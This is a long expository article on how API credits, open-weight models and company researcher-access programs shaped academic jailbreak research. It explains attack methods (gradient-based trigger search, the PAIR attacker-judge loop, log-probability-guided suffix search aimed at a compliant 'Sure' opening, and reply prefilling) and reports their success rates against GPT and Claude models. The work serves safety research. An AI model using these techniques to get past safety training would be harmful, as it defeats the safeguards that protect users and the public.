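# How API Credits, Open-Weight Models and Public Computing Shaped Academic Jailbreak Research

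## What a researcher needs from a model in order to attack it

A jailbreak is an input, or a change to the model itself, that gets a language model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Many academics have studied jailbreaks since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, mostly on models they could access cheaply. Some bought or received prepaid credits for an application programming interface (API), which lets software send text to a commercial model and get replies. Others downloaded open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can copy, and ran them on university machines or on computing time provided by a company or a government scheme. The type of access strongly affects what a researcher can do to a model.

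A language model is a program that computes, from the text so far, a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The software around the model draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, often billions of numbers, which the developer sets in two main stages of training described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In pre-training, the developer trains the model on a vast body of text for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model" that will continue more or less any text, including harmful requests. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the replies people prefer and penalises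 the ones they do not. Safety training is the part of post-training that makes the model refuse some requests. Building a leading model from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which no ordinary university group can afford, so an academic who wants to attack a current chat model has to use one that somebody else built.

A language model's refusals are probabilistic, like the rest of its output. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 2-7B, a small open-weight chat model from Meta. They sent it 50 harmful requests a hundred times each, in plain wording and with no attack. For half of the requests, an automated judge still found at least one harmful answer among the hundred replies, though the figure is rough because some replies were incoherent. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that safety training had made harmful answers unlikely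 but not impossible. On that reading, a jailbreak is anything that raises their probability again.

Researchers disagree on what counts as jailbreaking. The glossary by Bengio and colleagues limits it to prompts, while *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also counts fine-tuning, that is, further training of the model on a few harmful examples. The wider definition is better for questions about access, since only some kinds of access let an attacker retrain the model. Prompt injection is a separate problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a jailbreaker as a user working against the model's designer, whereas in a prompt injection a third party works against the user, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page that the model will read.

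### How researchers score an attack

Besides the attack, an experiment needs a target model, a set of harmful requests and a judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formalises the procedure. An attack is a transformation τ that turns a harmful request P into a new prompt τ(P), for example by adding a suffix. The target model L returns a response R. The judge J takes the response and the original request and outputs 1 for success or 0 for failure. If the researcher built τ on another model before trying it on L, it is a transfer attack. The requests usually come from a public collection. Wu and colleagues, for example, used the 510 harmful behaviours in HarmBench.

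The attack success rate is then the share of requests for which the attack worked. Nguyen and colleagues write it, for n requests q and up to K responses y to each, as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t \le K : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

A request counts as a success if any of its K tries succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name "attack success rate" is therefore misleading, because it suggests the share of attacks that succeed.

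The judge is one of two things in this formula that can change the number a great deal without any change in the attack. *AISafetyLab* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit that gathers published attacks and defences, sorts judges into three types: pattern matchers that look for stock refusal phrases, classifiers trained for the purpose, and general language models that follow written scoring instructions. Nguyen and colleagues ran one judge of each type over the same experiments. One attack translates the request into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and translates the reply back. Over 150 combinations of request and model, its success rate was 96.0% with the pattern matcher, 62.7% with the classifier and 2.7% with the instructed model. The team read the final replies from Vicuna, one of the three targets, and found that 31 of 50 merely translated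 the request back into English. The pattern matcher is plainly wrong about those replies, which contain no refusal phrase but no harmful information either. For an attack that wraps the request in nested fiction, the classifier gave a lower score than the instructed model (0% against 37.3%), and without independent human labels we can't tell which is more accurate.

Judges can also make two equally safe models look different. If α is the true success rate, the rate a researcher should expect to report is

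$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes the judge catches and FPR the share of failures it wrongly passes. Chouldechova and colleagues give a case in which α is 0.5 for two models and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the reported rates are 60% and 46%. The arithmetic requires a judge that catches 90% of successes and passes 30% of failures on one model, against 76% and 16% on the other. Using the same judge throughout, the usual precaution, does not help here.

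An attack's success also depends on K, the number of tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 0.01 that is 1% for a single try, about 60% for 90 tries and 98% for 392. A 2023 study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method, which leaves the prompt alone and varies only the sampling settings, and 31% for the greedy coordinate gradient attack (GCG), which searches for a suffix. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the first number was based on the best of 392 responses per request and the second on a single response. They also resampled plain requests 50 times each on Llama 2-7B at a high temperature and got 83%. That is close to the 88% that the strongest of 17 jailbreaks had reached on the same model in an earlier survey, though the survey used a different judge. The number of tries and the settings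 available to a researcher therefore directly affect the score, and both depend on access to the model.

### Levels of access

The table lists the levels of access an outside researcher may have, from least to most. Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes while producing its output. Gradients show how a small change in any input or weight would alter that output.

| Access | What an attacker can observe or change | Usual term |
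|---|---|---|
| Chat page | The attacker types messages and reads replies from the company's finished product. | black-box |
| Text-only API | The attacker's software sends prompts in bulk, reads the replies and can usually adjust a few settings, such as the randomness of the output. | black-box |
| API with log-probabilities or other controls | The attacker also sees the logarithms of the probabilities of possible next tokens, and so can tell whether a failed attempt came close. | grey-box |
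| Fine-tuning API | The attacker uploads training examples and the company retrains a copy of the model on them, which changes the weights without revealing them. | grey-box or white-box |
| Downloadable weights | The attacker can read and alter everything in the model, including weights, activations and gradients. | white-box |

What a researcher attacks depends on how they access the model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Systems often include filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. An attack through a company's service may have to get past those filters as well as the model's own training, and when it fails, it can be hard to tell whether the filters or the training stopped it. Someone who has downloaded the weights faces only the training,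 unless they add filters themselves.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, set out which techniques each level of access permits. Handwritten prompts, transfer attacks and gradient-free automated searches need only queries. Searches guided by output probabilities also need those probabilities. Attacks that use gradients or alter activations need access to the model's internals. A developer could in principle allow all of these without publishing the weights by running outsiders' code on its own servers, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. In practice, outsiders rarely get this much access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that even evaluators invited by companies often have only black-box access, and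 sometimes have a week or less to test the model.

Papers use the colour terms less consistently than the table suggests. Charnock and colleagues call access to log-probabilities "grey-box", Nasr and colleagues call it black-box "with logits" (the raw scores behind the probabilities), and Wu and colleagues class attacks that use log-probabilities as white-box. Fine-tuning on one's own data is grey-box for Charnock and colleagues but white-box for Casper and colleagues. Two papers that both report a "black-box" success rate may therefore have given their attackers different information, so the only safe course is to check which signals each attack used.

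### The position before 2023

Research on attacking machine-learning models began well before chatbots, largely with images. An adversarial example is an input, typically a picture with changes too small to notice, that makes a classifier give the wrong label. The standard way to find one follows the model's gradient, so the attacker needs access to the model's internals. Academics usually had this access because image classifiers were small enough to train themselves or download. Casper and colleagues note that most academic evaluation of AI systems has historically used models with openly available parameters, data and methods. According to Nasr and colleagues, gradient algorithms needed little computation and broke defences far more reliably than any human could.

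The same approach carried over to text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for short strings of tokens that push a model towards a chosen output when placed in front of any input. The search starts from a dummy string, such as the word "the" repeated. The vectors that represent tokens inside the model are known as embeddings, and for each position in the string the search takes the gradient of the error with respect to the current token's embedding. It uses that gradient to estimate how much every other token in the vocabulary would reduce the error:

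$$\arg\min_{e' \in V}\; (e' - e)^{\top} \nabla_{e} \mathcal{L}$$

Here e is the current embedding, V the set of all embeddings and 𝓛 the error averaged over a batch of examples. The search then tests the top-ranked candidates, keeps those that perform best and repeats. Ranking the whole vocabulary this way takes less compute than running the model once, which is why the attack was practical on academic hardware. GCG, four years later, edits its suffixes by a similar token-by-token substitution.

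Most of the targets were small models for sentiment analysis, logical inference and reading comprehension. The only general text generator was GPT-2, in the 117-million-parameter version that OpenAI had publicly released. Using thirty handwritten racist sentences as the goal, the search found a nonsensical six-token string after which 63 of 100 samples contained an explicitly racist statement. The same string produced such statements in 58% of samples from the 345-million-parameter version. GPT-2 had no safety training to make it refuse, so this was not strictly a jailbreak. But a lot of later jailbreak work used the same procedure, in which a researcher optimises an attack on a small downloadable model and then tries it on a bigger one.

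The companies that built chat models kept them in-house, and the first large studies that red-teamed these models, meaning they deliberately searched for harmful outputs, came from inside those companies. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, used one language model to write test questions for another. Seven people built the project's code for training language models by reinforcement learning, and other colleagues supported the infrastructure. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, collected 38,961 attacks on models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. It compared a plain language model, one prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, one that generated several replies and discarded the worse ones, and one trained with reinforcement learning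 from human feedback (RLHF). Larger RLHF models were harder to attack, but size made no clear difference for the other types. Anthropic published the attacks and kept the models, so outsiders could study which attacks had worked but could not rerun them on the same models.

Within about a year of these studies, anyone with a browser could use a safety-trained chat model, APIs sold access by the token, and companies and universities had released chat models with downloadable weights. Many academic jailbreak papers followed. Access to weights must account for the attacks that use gradients, because nobody outside the company can take gradients of a closed model, but most attacks don't need them. Nine of the thirteen attacks in the toolkit by Zhang and colleagues need only text in and text out, so anyone with an API account could have aimed them at a leading commercial model. Zhang and colleagues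 ran all thirteen on Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model. They said they chose it because its weak safety would bring out the differences between methods, and they did not mention cost. Habit may also matter. Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers treated language models like image classifiers and so built automated attacks, although expert humans writing prompts by hand routinely do better.

Cheap access may have steered which models and attacks academics studied, or it may only have lowered the cost of work they would have done anyway. If it steered them, their targets should change when the terms of access change, and the published results may describe easily accessible models better than the ones most people use. If it only lowered costs, then without the credits, downloads and donated machines there would have been fewer papers and smaller samples, on much the same subjects.

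## Free API credits and researcher access programs

Companies that sell access to closed models through an API also give academics some access for free, usually as prepaid credits for the same models that any customer can buy. The credits save researchers money but don't include access to weights, gradients or unreleased models. If these grants steered jailbreak research, they did so through the choice of recipients and topics and the rules attached to the credits.

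### OpenAI's Researcher Access Program

When OpenAI opened its API in 2020, researchers needed permission more than money because the API was in private beta. It served models from the GPT-3 family, the predecessors of ChatGPT. OpenAI offered an API instead of releasing the weights partly so that it could cut off customers who misused the models. In September 2020 the company described an "academic access program", through which outsiders helped it study potential misuse. The program had tens of thousands of applicants but had started with very few researchers, among them people at the Middlebury Institute, the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. OpenAI was giving priority to proposals on fairness and representation.

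OpenAI dropped the waiting list for GPT-3 in November 2021, as Axios reported in *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021). Developers in supported countries could then sign up and start at once, so a research program could offer little beyond a subsidy. OpenAI used an early web form, *Researcher Access Program Application*, to ask for a research question, a timeline, a budget and any past work it should read. It also asked which "models available for researchers" the applicant wanted, so it may at some point have offered researchers models that were not on its public list.

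OpenAI paused applications to its Researcher Access Program on 4 November 2024, saying it was updating its processing systems and expected to resume reviews that December. A user copied the notice into a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *OpenAI Researcher Access Application Disappeared from SurveyMonkey Apply*. The program reopened on 3 February 2025.

The terms that followed, set out in OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, require applicants to be currently affiliated with an academic institution, another research organisation or a nonprofit that does research, and to be in a country where OpenAI supports the API. They apply through SurveyMonkey Apply, an outside service, describing their research question and how they plan to use OpenAI's products. OpenAI staff review applications in March, June, September and December, judging whether each proposal fits the program's priorities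 and checking that the applicant and institution are genuine. Successful applicants receive up to $1,000 in credits, typically four to six weeks after the review. Someone who applies just after one review could wait more than four months, a long time in a field where models change several times a year.

The credits work on any publicly available OpenAI model and expire after 12 months. OpenAI does not extend them, add to them or transfer them to a new employer, but a researcher who needs more may file a new application. The credits do not raise an account's rate limits, which cap how fast it can send requests. Researchers have to ask for an increase separately, and an account on the free tier first needs a payment card. Rate limits matter for jailbreak research because automated attacks send many prompts for each harmful request they test.

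OpenAI invites proposals on attacks. On its application portal, it asks how "systems like the API" can be misused and what kinds of red teaming would help developers. Under robustness, it asks whether a model can be trained to satisfy safety properties very reliably "even under adversarial inputs". A jailbreak study could address any of these questions. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* page also listed the questions on misuse and red teaming, but it had no robustness heading and added topics such as economic impacts and human-AI interaction. The difference probably matters little to applicants, since OpenAI calls the portal's questions illustrative and accepts proposals on others.

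Grant holders remain subject to OpenAI's usage policies, which are more restrictive than the list of interests suggests. The 2024 version, as copied on the site WiredWhite, prohibited circumventing safeguards, with exceptions for work that OpenAI supported and for certain research. OpenAI has since replaced that text. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibit using its services for weapons development, illicit activities and the promotion of self-harm, among other things, and jailbreak researchers' test requests typically cover these subjects. OpenAI says it supports responsible safety research, but a grant holder who receives a warning or a suspension has to appeal through the help centre like anyone else.

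It is unclear whether OpenAI's Researcher Access program still runs. The trade publication R&D World described it as a current source of API credits at the end of July 2026, and OpenAI's application portal was live in August. In September the compiler of a directory of startup offers wrote, in an entry titled *OpenAI for Startups*, that the Researcher Access route was "no longer offered" and that no page owned by OpenAI had an application form or a credit amount as of 14 September. The entry mentions the research program only in passing and cites no announcement from OpenAI. OpenAI's own page is better evidence, but it is a few weeks older, and the company could have closed the program in between.

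### Anthropic's safety credits

Anthropic says in *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* that it has given selected safety and societal-impact researchers access to its Claude models since 2022, before Claude went on sale. By 2024, alignment researchers unknown to the company could also request access informally, by sending their institution, role, professional profiles, two or three sentences about their research plan and links to their most relevant alignment work. Anthropic promised to reply within a few business days.

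That route later became the External Researcher Access Program, through which Anthropic gives free API credits for AI safety and alignment research. The program covers only public models. Researchers from any discipline can also buy credits without applying, according to Anthropic's help pages.

Jailbreak research fits the subject of Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program, but participants get no protection from enforcement. Anthropic explains this most fully on the help page for a different program, AI for Science, where it answers a question about how red-teamers can avoid having their accounts flagged. It says that jailbreaking research "plays a crucial role in improving AI safety", but that participants are not exempt from its usage policy and that its Trust & Safety team will act when an organisation's prompts reach certain violation rates. The External Researcher Access Program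 has the same condition.

A rate threshold is particularly awkward for this kind of research because someone running a test set such as HarmBench sends almost nothing but prohibited requests, while an ordinary customer may send one occasionally. A researcher who closely follows the program's stated purpose may therefore look much like the people an automated monitor is meant to catch. Anthropic does not publish the threshold on that page, so researchers can't plan an experiment to stay below it.

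### Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Meta

Google's Gemini Academic Program, described in *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*, offers API credits and higher rate limits to faculty, staff and PhD students at academic institutions in supported countries. Google reviews applications monthly and doesn't say how much credit it gives. It is interested in evaluation methods and benchmarks in areas such as safety and instruction following. It also quotes an academic who tests whether pop-up windows distract Gemini when it operates a computer, which is robustness research but not jailbreaking. Google neither invites nor excludes attacks on the model's refusals, but it reserves the right to grant and remove credits at its discretion.

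The program was still accepting applications in June 2026, according to a copy of Google's documentation in Tech Dev Notes' *pages/gemini-for-research.txt* (2026). An older version also promoted fine-tuning and log-probabilities as research tools, but the June copy mentions neither. Both features are useful to attackers, so their omission may matter more for jailbreak research than the size of the grant. Google separately gives credits for its cloud computing service, which a 2024 Google text limited to $1,000 for PhD students.

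Microsoft offered far more money, but for a short period. *Accelerate Foundation Models Research* (2023), a call for proposals that opened that August, offered up to $20,000 in Azure cloud credits until the end of January 2024. Researchers could prompt GPT-4, prompt and fine-tune GPT-3 models, and run open-weight models including Llama 2. A jailbreak researcher could in principle have used a single grant to build an attack on an open model and try it on a closed one. The suggested topics included robustness and risk mitigation.

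The program's conditions were more restrictive than that list suggests. According to Microsoft's *How to apply* (2023), the lead researcher had to be full-time faculty, and the project had to match the approved uses of Microsoft's OpenAI service and follow its code of conduct. Applicants had 19 days to submit a proposal, which Microsoft could publicise and did not have to keep confidential. The program has since ended, and Microsoft now directs academics to a successor on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act over many steps.

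Cohere, a Canadian developer, gives free use of its API through its research arm, Cohere Labs. The *Catalyst Grant Program* accepts applications all year for work of public benefit or open science, with a focus on education, healthcare, climate change and sustainability. An earlier Cohere grant was for academics who aimed to release what Cohere Labs called "a peer-reviewed scientific artifact".

Cohere was also unusually explicit about attacks. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) compared the policies of seven AI companies and quoted Cohere's usage policy, which permitted intentional stress testing and adversarial attacks on the API. Researchers had to report any violating output to Cohere immediately and could use it only to document the attack responsibly, a fairly mild condition on publication. The permission applied to every customer, with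 or without a grant.

Longpre and colleagues counted Meta as providing researcher access because it had released the weights of Llama 2. A researcher who downloads the model needs no API credits and has no account that Meta could suspend. Meta's licence still applies, but nobody at the company reads the prompts. For attack research, this is more useful than $1,000 of credits if the researcher has a machine that can run the model.

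### Larger gifts for using AI in science

The biggest academic offers are for people who use AI in research, and they have grown quickly. Anthropic launched AI for Science in 2025, with up to $20,000 in API credits per successful applicant, according to the University of British Columbia's *Anthropic's AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025). The credits lasted six months. In August 2026 Anthropic raised the limit to $50,000 per project, fifty times the most that OpenAI gives for a study of misuse, and added 10,000 free or discounted Claude subscriptions for scientists.

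Anthropic set up the program to speed up scientific discovery, particularly in biology. Eligible fields include computer science, so the subject alone doesn't rule out a jailbreak proposal. Staff judge applications on scientific merit, potential impact and how useful Claude would be, and screen them for biological misuse. The program doesn't list attack research among its aims or exempt it from enforcement.

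The program's official rules of 25 August 2026 exclude residents of several countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Recipients must take part in surveys and interviews, and they let Anthropic use their names and likenesses in advertising. The rules do not restrict what recipients publish, so they would allow a researcher to write about a serious weakness found in Claude while using these credits, though the usage policy would still apply to how the researcher found it.

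OpenAI announced a larger program on 29 July 2026. *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* promised free access for 100,000 researchers by the end of 2027, starting with 10,000, as part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside science. Each approved researcher could invite four collaborators. At the launch, Axios reported in *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* that each seat was roughly equivalent to a $200-a-month subscription. A year of one seat was therefore worth about $2,400.

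The offer has since shrunk. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* help page, the round that opened on 23 November 2026 gives an approved researcher three seats on the cheaper Plus plan for up to a year. Applicants must be research faculty or postdocs with recent publications in an eligible field, such as computer science.

OpenAI's announcement does not invite people to test the models' safety, nor does it exempt those who do from its general usage policies, which apply to the free seats as they do to its other services. The seats are also poorly suited to safety testing because they provide the ChatGPT interface and OpenAI's coding assistant, but no API credits for running prompts in bulk. A study like the one by Nguyen and colleagues needs thousands of replies, which would be impractical to collect by hand in a chat window. Axios noted that the program was aimed more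 at mathematics and the sciences than at people who study AI itself, who often ask for weights and training data.

OpenAI gives comparable sums to a few safety researchers. Its Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, pays a weekly stipend and about $15,000 a month in computing credits, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research*. The credits total about $70,000 over nearly five months. Fellows get mentors from OpenAI but no access to its internal systems.

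The terms differ more in purpose than in the access they provide:

| Program | Gift | Position on attack research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in API credits for 12 months | OpenAI invites red teaming; its usage policies apply. |
| Anthropic: External Researcher Access Program | API credits for safety and alignment work | The subject fits; the usage policy applies in full. |
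| Google: Gemini Academic Program | API credits and higher rate limits, with no published amount | Google invites safety evaluation and does not mention jailbreaks. |
| Microsoft: Accelerate Foundation Models Research (ended) | Up to $20,000 in cloud credits for about four months | Microsoft invited robustness work within its approved uses. |
| Cohere Labs: Catalyst Grants | Free API access | Cohere's 2024 usage policy allowed attacks if the researcher reported violating output. |
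| Anthropic: AI for Science | Up to $50,000 in API credits per project | The program has another purpose; the usage policy applies in full. |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Free ChatGPT seats for up to 12 months | The program has another purpose; its announcement does not mention attacks. |

### Who gets chosen, and by whom

Longpre and colleagues, a group of 23 researchers mostly at American universities, made the main criticisms of these programs in March 2024, including favouritism. They reported "a strong impression" among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees improved the chances of getting into its programs. This evidence is informal. It comes from conversations among the team and their colleagues, and they warn that the sample is skewed towards people who had chosen to do safety research anyway. Testing the claim would require comparing accepted and rejected applicants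 by institution and connections, but the program pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not include these figures.

The selection rules give some support to the criticism, at least to the claim that these programs favor established researchers. In 2024, Anthropic asked researchers applying by email for a record of alignment work, which a newcomer would not have. Microsoft accepted only full-time faculty as lead researchers. OpenAI, by contrast, encourages early-stage researchers to apply to its small credit program and says it especially wants to help those with limited money and institutional support.

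OpenAI has also used a lottery, which prevents favouritism among eligible applicants, but for free ChatGPT seats rather than safety credits. *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), a University of Oklahoma notice to staff, reports more than 13,000 applications in the first wave, representing up to 65,000 seats, for a first cohort of 10,000. If all those applicants were eligible and wanted their full allocation, the first cohort covered about 15% of the requested seats. Applicants needed a recent paper on a preprint server, and students could join only by invitation.

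The second complaint was that applications went unanswered. Longpre and colleagues wrote that applicants without connections might hear nothing, and suggested that companies had backlogs and too few staff to clear them. OpenAI warned on its early form that only successful applicants would hear back. In 2023 a forum user who signed as Madie reported getting no answer to an application submitted in early May. Another applicant wrote in the 2024 thread that the portal no longer showed their application. These posts show that the problem existed but not how common it was, because people who got a prompt answer had little reason to post.

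OpenAI has partly answered this complaint. It now says in its FAQ that it will email applicants once staff have reviewed their applications, and that they should not expect news before the quarterly review ends. In a later forum post, *Research Access Program*, apparently from December 2025, an applicant worried about having no email confirmation a few days after applying. That wait was normal under OpenAI's timetable, but the applicant's message to the contact address on the form had also bounced. Anthropic still tells AI for Science applicants that it cannot reply individually to those it turns down, because there are too many, and Microsoft's 2023 terms ruled out feedback altogether.

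Longpre and colleagues' most serious objection was that the company under test chooses the testers. It can prefer researchers who share its outlook, and a researcher who hopes for another grant has a reason to go easy on its products. They compare this conflict of interest to that of a firm picking its own auditor. The companies' terms give them wide discretion. Anthropic, for example, selects AI for Science recipients "in its sole discretion" and can change or cancel the program at any time.

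This objection is weaker for small credit grants than for programs that control access itself. Since 2021 a researcher whom OpenAI turns down has been able to buy the same access, and Anthropic tells applicants that they can buy credits while they wait. The company's choice therefore determines who pays. A $1,000 grant is unlikely to determine whether a funded group runs a study, but it could well do so for a student with no budget, the kind of applicant OpenAI says it most wants to help. Longpre and colleagues don't identify a grant holder who softened a finding, so their case rests on incentives. They report that fear of reprisals can push researchers towards milder attacks, but that fear applies equally to people who pay for their own access.

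"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed letting universities, nonprofits or a public body such as the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource approve researchers on the companies' behalf. It cited the University of Michigan's role as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. If companies kept the decision themselves, they should at least publish their criteria, answer every application by a deadline and give reasons for refusals. OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its promise of legal protection to academic research on model safety, but its own staff still review grant applications and choose the recipients.

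Delegation also has drawbacks. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a company could pick only a few partners or leave out its critics. An outside body may also favor established researchers. For the University of Toronto's *Claude API Credit Award*, for example, a university institute chooses the recipients, and it asks every principal investigator on a team to show that they have won or applied for an external grant as lead applicant in the past three years.

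## How features of commercial APIs shaped attacks on closed models

API credits pay for requests, but the API's features determine what a researcher can do with each one. Companies built these features for ordinary customers. Some APIs returned the model's word probabilities along with its reply, some let the customer write the first words of the reply, and some retrained a copy of the model on examples the customer uploaded. In 2023 and 2024, academics used all three to attack closed models. Companies have since withdrawn or restricted several of these features, so researchers can't try some of the published attacks against current models.

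### Text only: one model rewriting prompts for another

With text-only access, an attacker learns about a failure only from the wording of the reply. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, used that wording to automate what a persistent human would do. Their method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), sets one language model, the attacker, to work on the target in a loop:

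1. The researchers give the attacker model a harmful request and instructions for one style of persuasion: role-play, an appeal to logic or an appeal to authority.
2. The attacker writes a candidate prompt and a short assessment of how it improves on earlier ones.
3. The target replies to that prompt alone, with no memory of earlier attempts.
4. A judge model scores the reply 1 or 0. A 1 ends the loop. After a 0, the software adds the prompt, the reply and the score to the attacker's conversation, and the attacker tries again.

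Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these conversations in parallel for up to three rounds each, so PAIR sent at most 90 prompts per harmful request. They kept the conversations short because most successes came in the first or second round. In runs longer than 50 rounds, the attacker got stuck repeating itself.

On a public set of 100 harmful requests, PAIR succeeded on 73% with Gemini-Pro, 51% with GPT-3.5, 48% with GPT-4, 3% with Claude Instant 1.2 and 0% with Claude 2.1. The "twenty queries" in the paper's title refers only to successful attacks. Successful attacks on GPT-4 took 23.7 queries on average, and failed ones ran to the query limit. If every failure took 90 queries, PAIR sent GPT-4 about 58 prompts per request, or roughly 120 per success.

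The judge was Llama Guard, a safety classifier. On 100 replies labelled by people, it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 7% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks. PAIR stops at the first reply the judge accepts, so each request has up to 90 chances of a false positive. PAIR's score of zero on Claude 2.1 suggests that the judge seldom mistook plain refusals for jailbreaks, so the scores are probably not badly inflated.

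PAIR worked best with an open-weight model as the attacker. It succeeded on 88% of requests against Vicuna when Mixtral was the attacker, compared with 69% for GPT-3.5. Chao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's safety training interfered. PAIR doesn't require access to model weights, but it worked better because Mixtral's were public.

The computing power needed for gradient-based attacks also pushed researchers towards text-only ones. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024), which presents another text-only method, partly attributes the interest in such methods to this need for powerful machines. Chao and colleagues likewise stress that PAIR needs no graphics processor. GCG can be used against a closed model only as a transfer attack, and it transferred unevenly. Of the attacks that had worked on Vicuna, 57% of GCG's and 52% of PAIR's also worked on GPT-3.5, while only 4% of GCG's and 27% of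 PAIR's worked on GPT-4.

A company can't stop PAIR by withdrawing a feature, because the method uses only the basic service, but it can add filters. Chao and colleagues tested one that blocks improbable-looking text. It cut PAIR's success rate from 51% to 17% on GPT-3.5 but only from 48% to 40% on GPT-4, since PAIR's prompts read like ordinary English. Companies now run more capable filters. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, safety classifiers check requests to Claude Fable 5.2, and the API reports a category when it declines one. That label should help researchers tell a filter's block from the model's own refusal.

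### Log-probabilities: measuring how close a failure came

In December 2023, OpenAI began returning log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each position in its chat models' replies. An attacker can use them to see which of two refused prompts came closer to working.

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) used log-probabilities in a search that needs no gradients. The team, at the Swiss university EPFL, started with a handwritten template that surrounds the harmful request with rules about how to answer. They added a 25-token suffix and changed a few neighbouring tokens in it at random. They kept the change if it raised the log-probability that the reply would open with a compliant word such as "Sure". Otherwise they undid it and tried another, for up to 10,000 rounds.

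Suppose, for illustration, that "Sure" starts with a log-probability of −9.2, a probability of about 0.0001. One random change to the prompt lowers it to −9.9, or 0.00005, and the search discards the change. Another raises it to −8.1, or 0.0003, and the search keeps it. The model would almost certainly refuse all three prompts, and someone reading only the replies would need tens of thousands of them to notice that the third prompt was better. After hundreds of small gains, the log-probability might reach −0.7, and the model would then start to comply about half the time. The first word matters because the model computes each token from all the preceding text, including its own words, so a refusal is less likely once the reply has opened with agreement.

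The search helped most where the template did poorly. On 50 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as judge, the template alone succeeded 100% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 28% of the time on GPT-4 Turbo. Adding search, starting from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request (which the team calls self-transfer), raised the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo to 96%. On GPT-4o, the success rate was 0% with the standard template, 72% with a customised one, and 100% with the customised template plus search and self-transfer.

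These measurements are generous, since the team allowed up to ten restarts per request, although one was usually enough. The team also warns that a reply the judge scores as perfect may be of no real use to a criminal. Even so, the gain from 28% to 96% on the same requests with the same judge is too large to attribute to scoring.

OpenAI's API also hindered the search, apparently by accident. When Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times with the randomness turned off and a fixed seed, the log-probabilities still varied. As a result, the search sometimes kept a bad change or dropped a good one. The API returned log-probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, but this was less of an obstacle because a suitable template usually brought the target word into that list.

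Andriushchenko and colleagues received support for this study from companies whose models they attacked. They thank OpenAI for credits from its Researcher Access Program, which went towards an attack that defeated OpenAI's own safety training, and Anthropic for free access to Claude.

### Prefilling: starting the reply for the model

Anthropic didn't provide log-probabilities for Claude, so the EPFL team could not run their search on it. They first tried suffixes they had optimised on GPT-4, so the log-probabilities that OpenAI exposed also helped in attacks on Claude.

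They then used a feature that OpenAI did not commonly offer. Anthropic's API accepted a conversation that ended partway through Claude's reply, and Claude carried on from there. Prefilling, as this is known, is useful to ordinary customers who want a reply in a fixed format. An attacker can use it to write a compliant opening and skip the search entirely. Andriushchenko and colleagues combined it with their template and got these success rates:

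| Target | Suffix transferred from GPT-4 | Prefilled reply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 100%, with several false positives |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 100% |

Prefilling worked on both models that had completely resisted the transferred suffixes. The result for Claude 2.1 is the weakest, since the attack took up to 100 restarts and GPT-4 judged some harmless replies to be successful jailbreaks.

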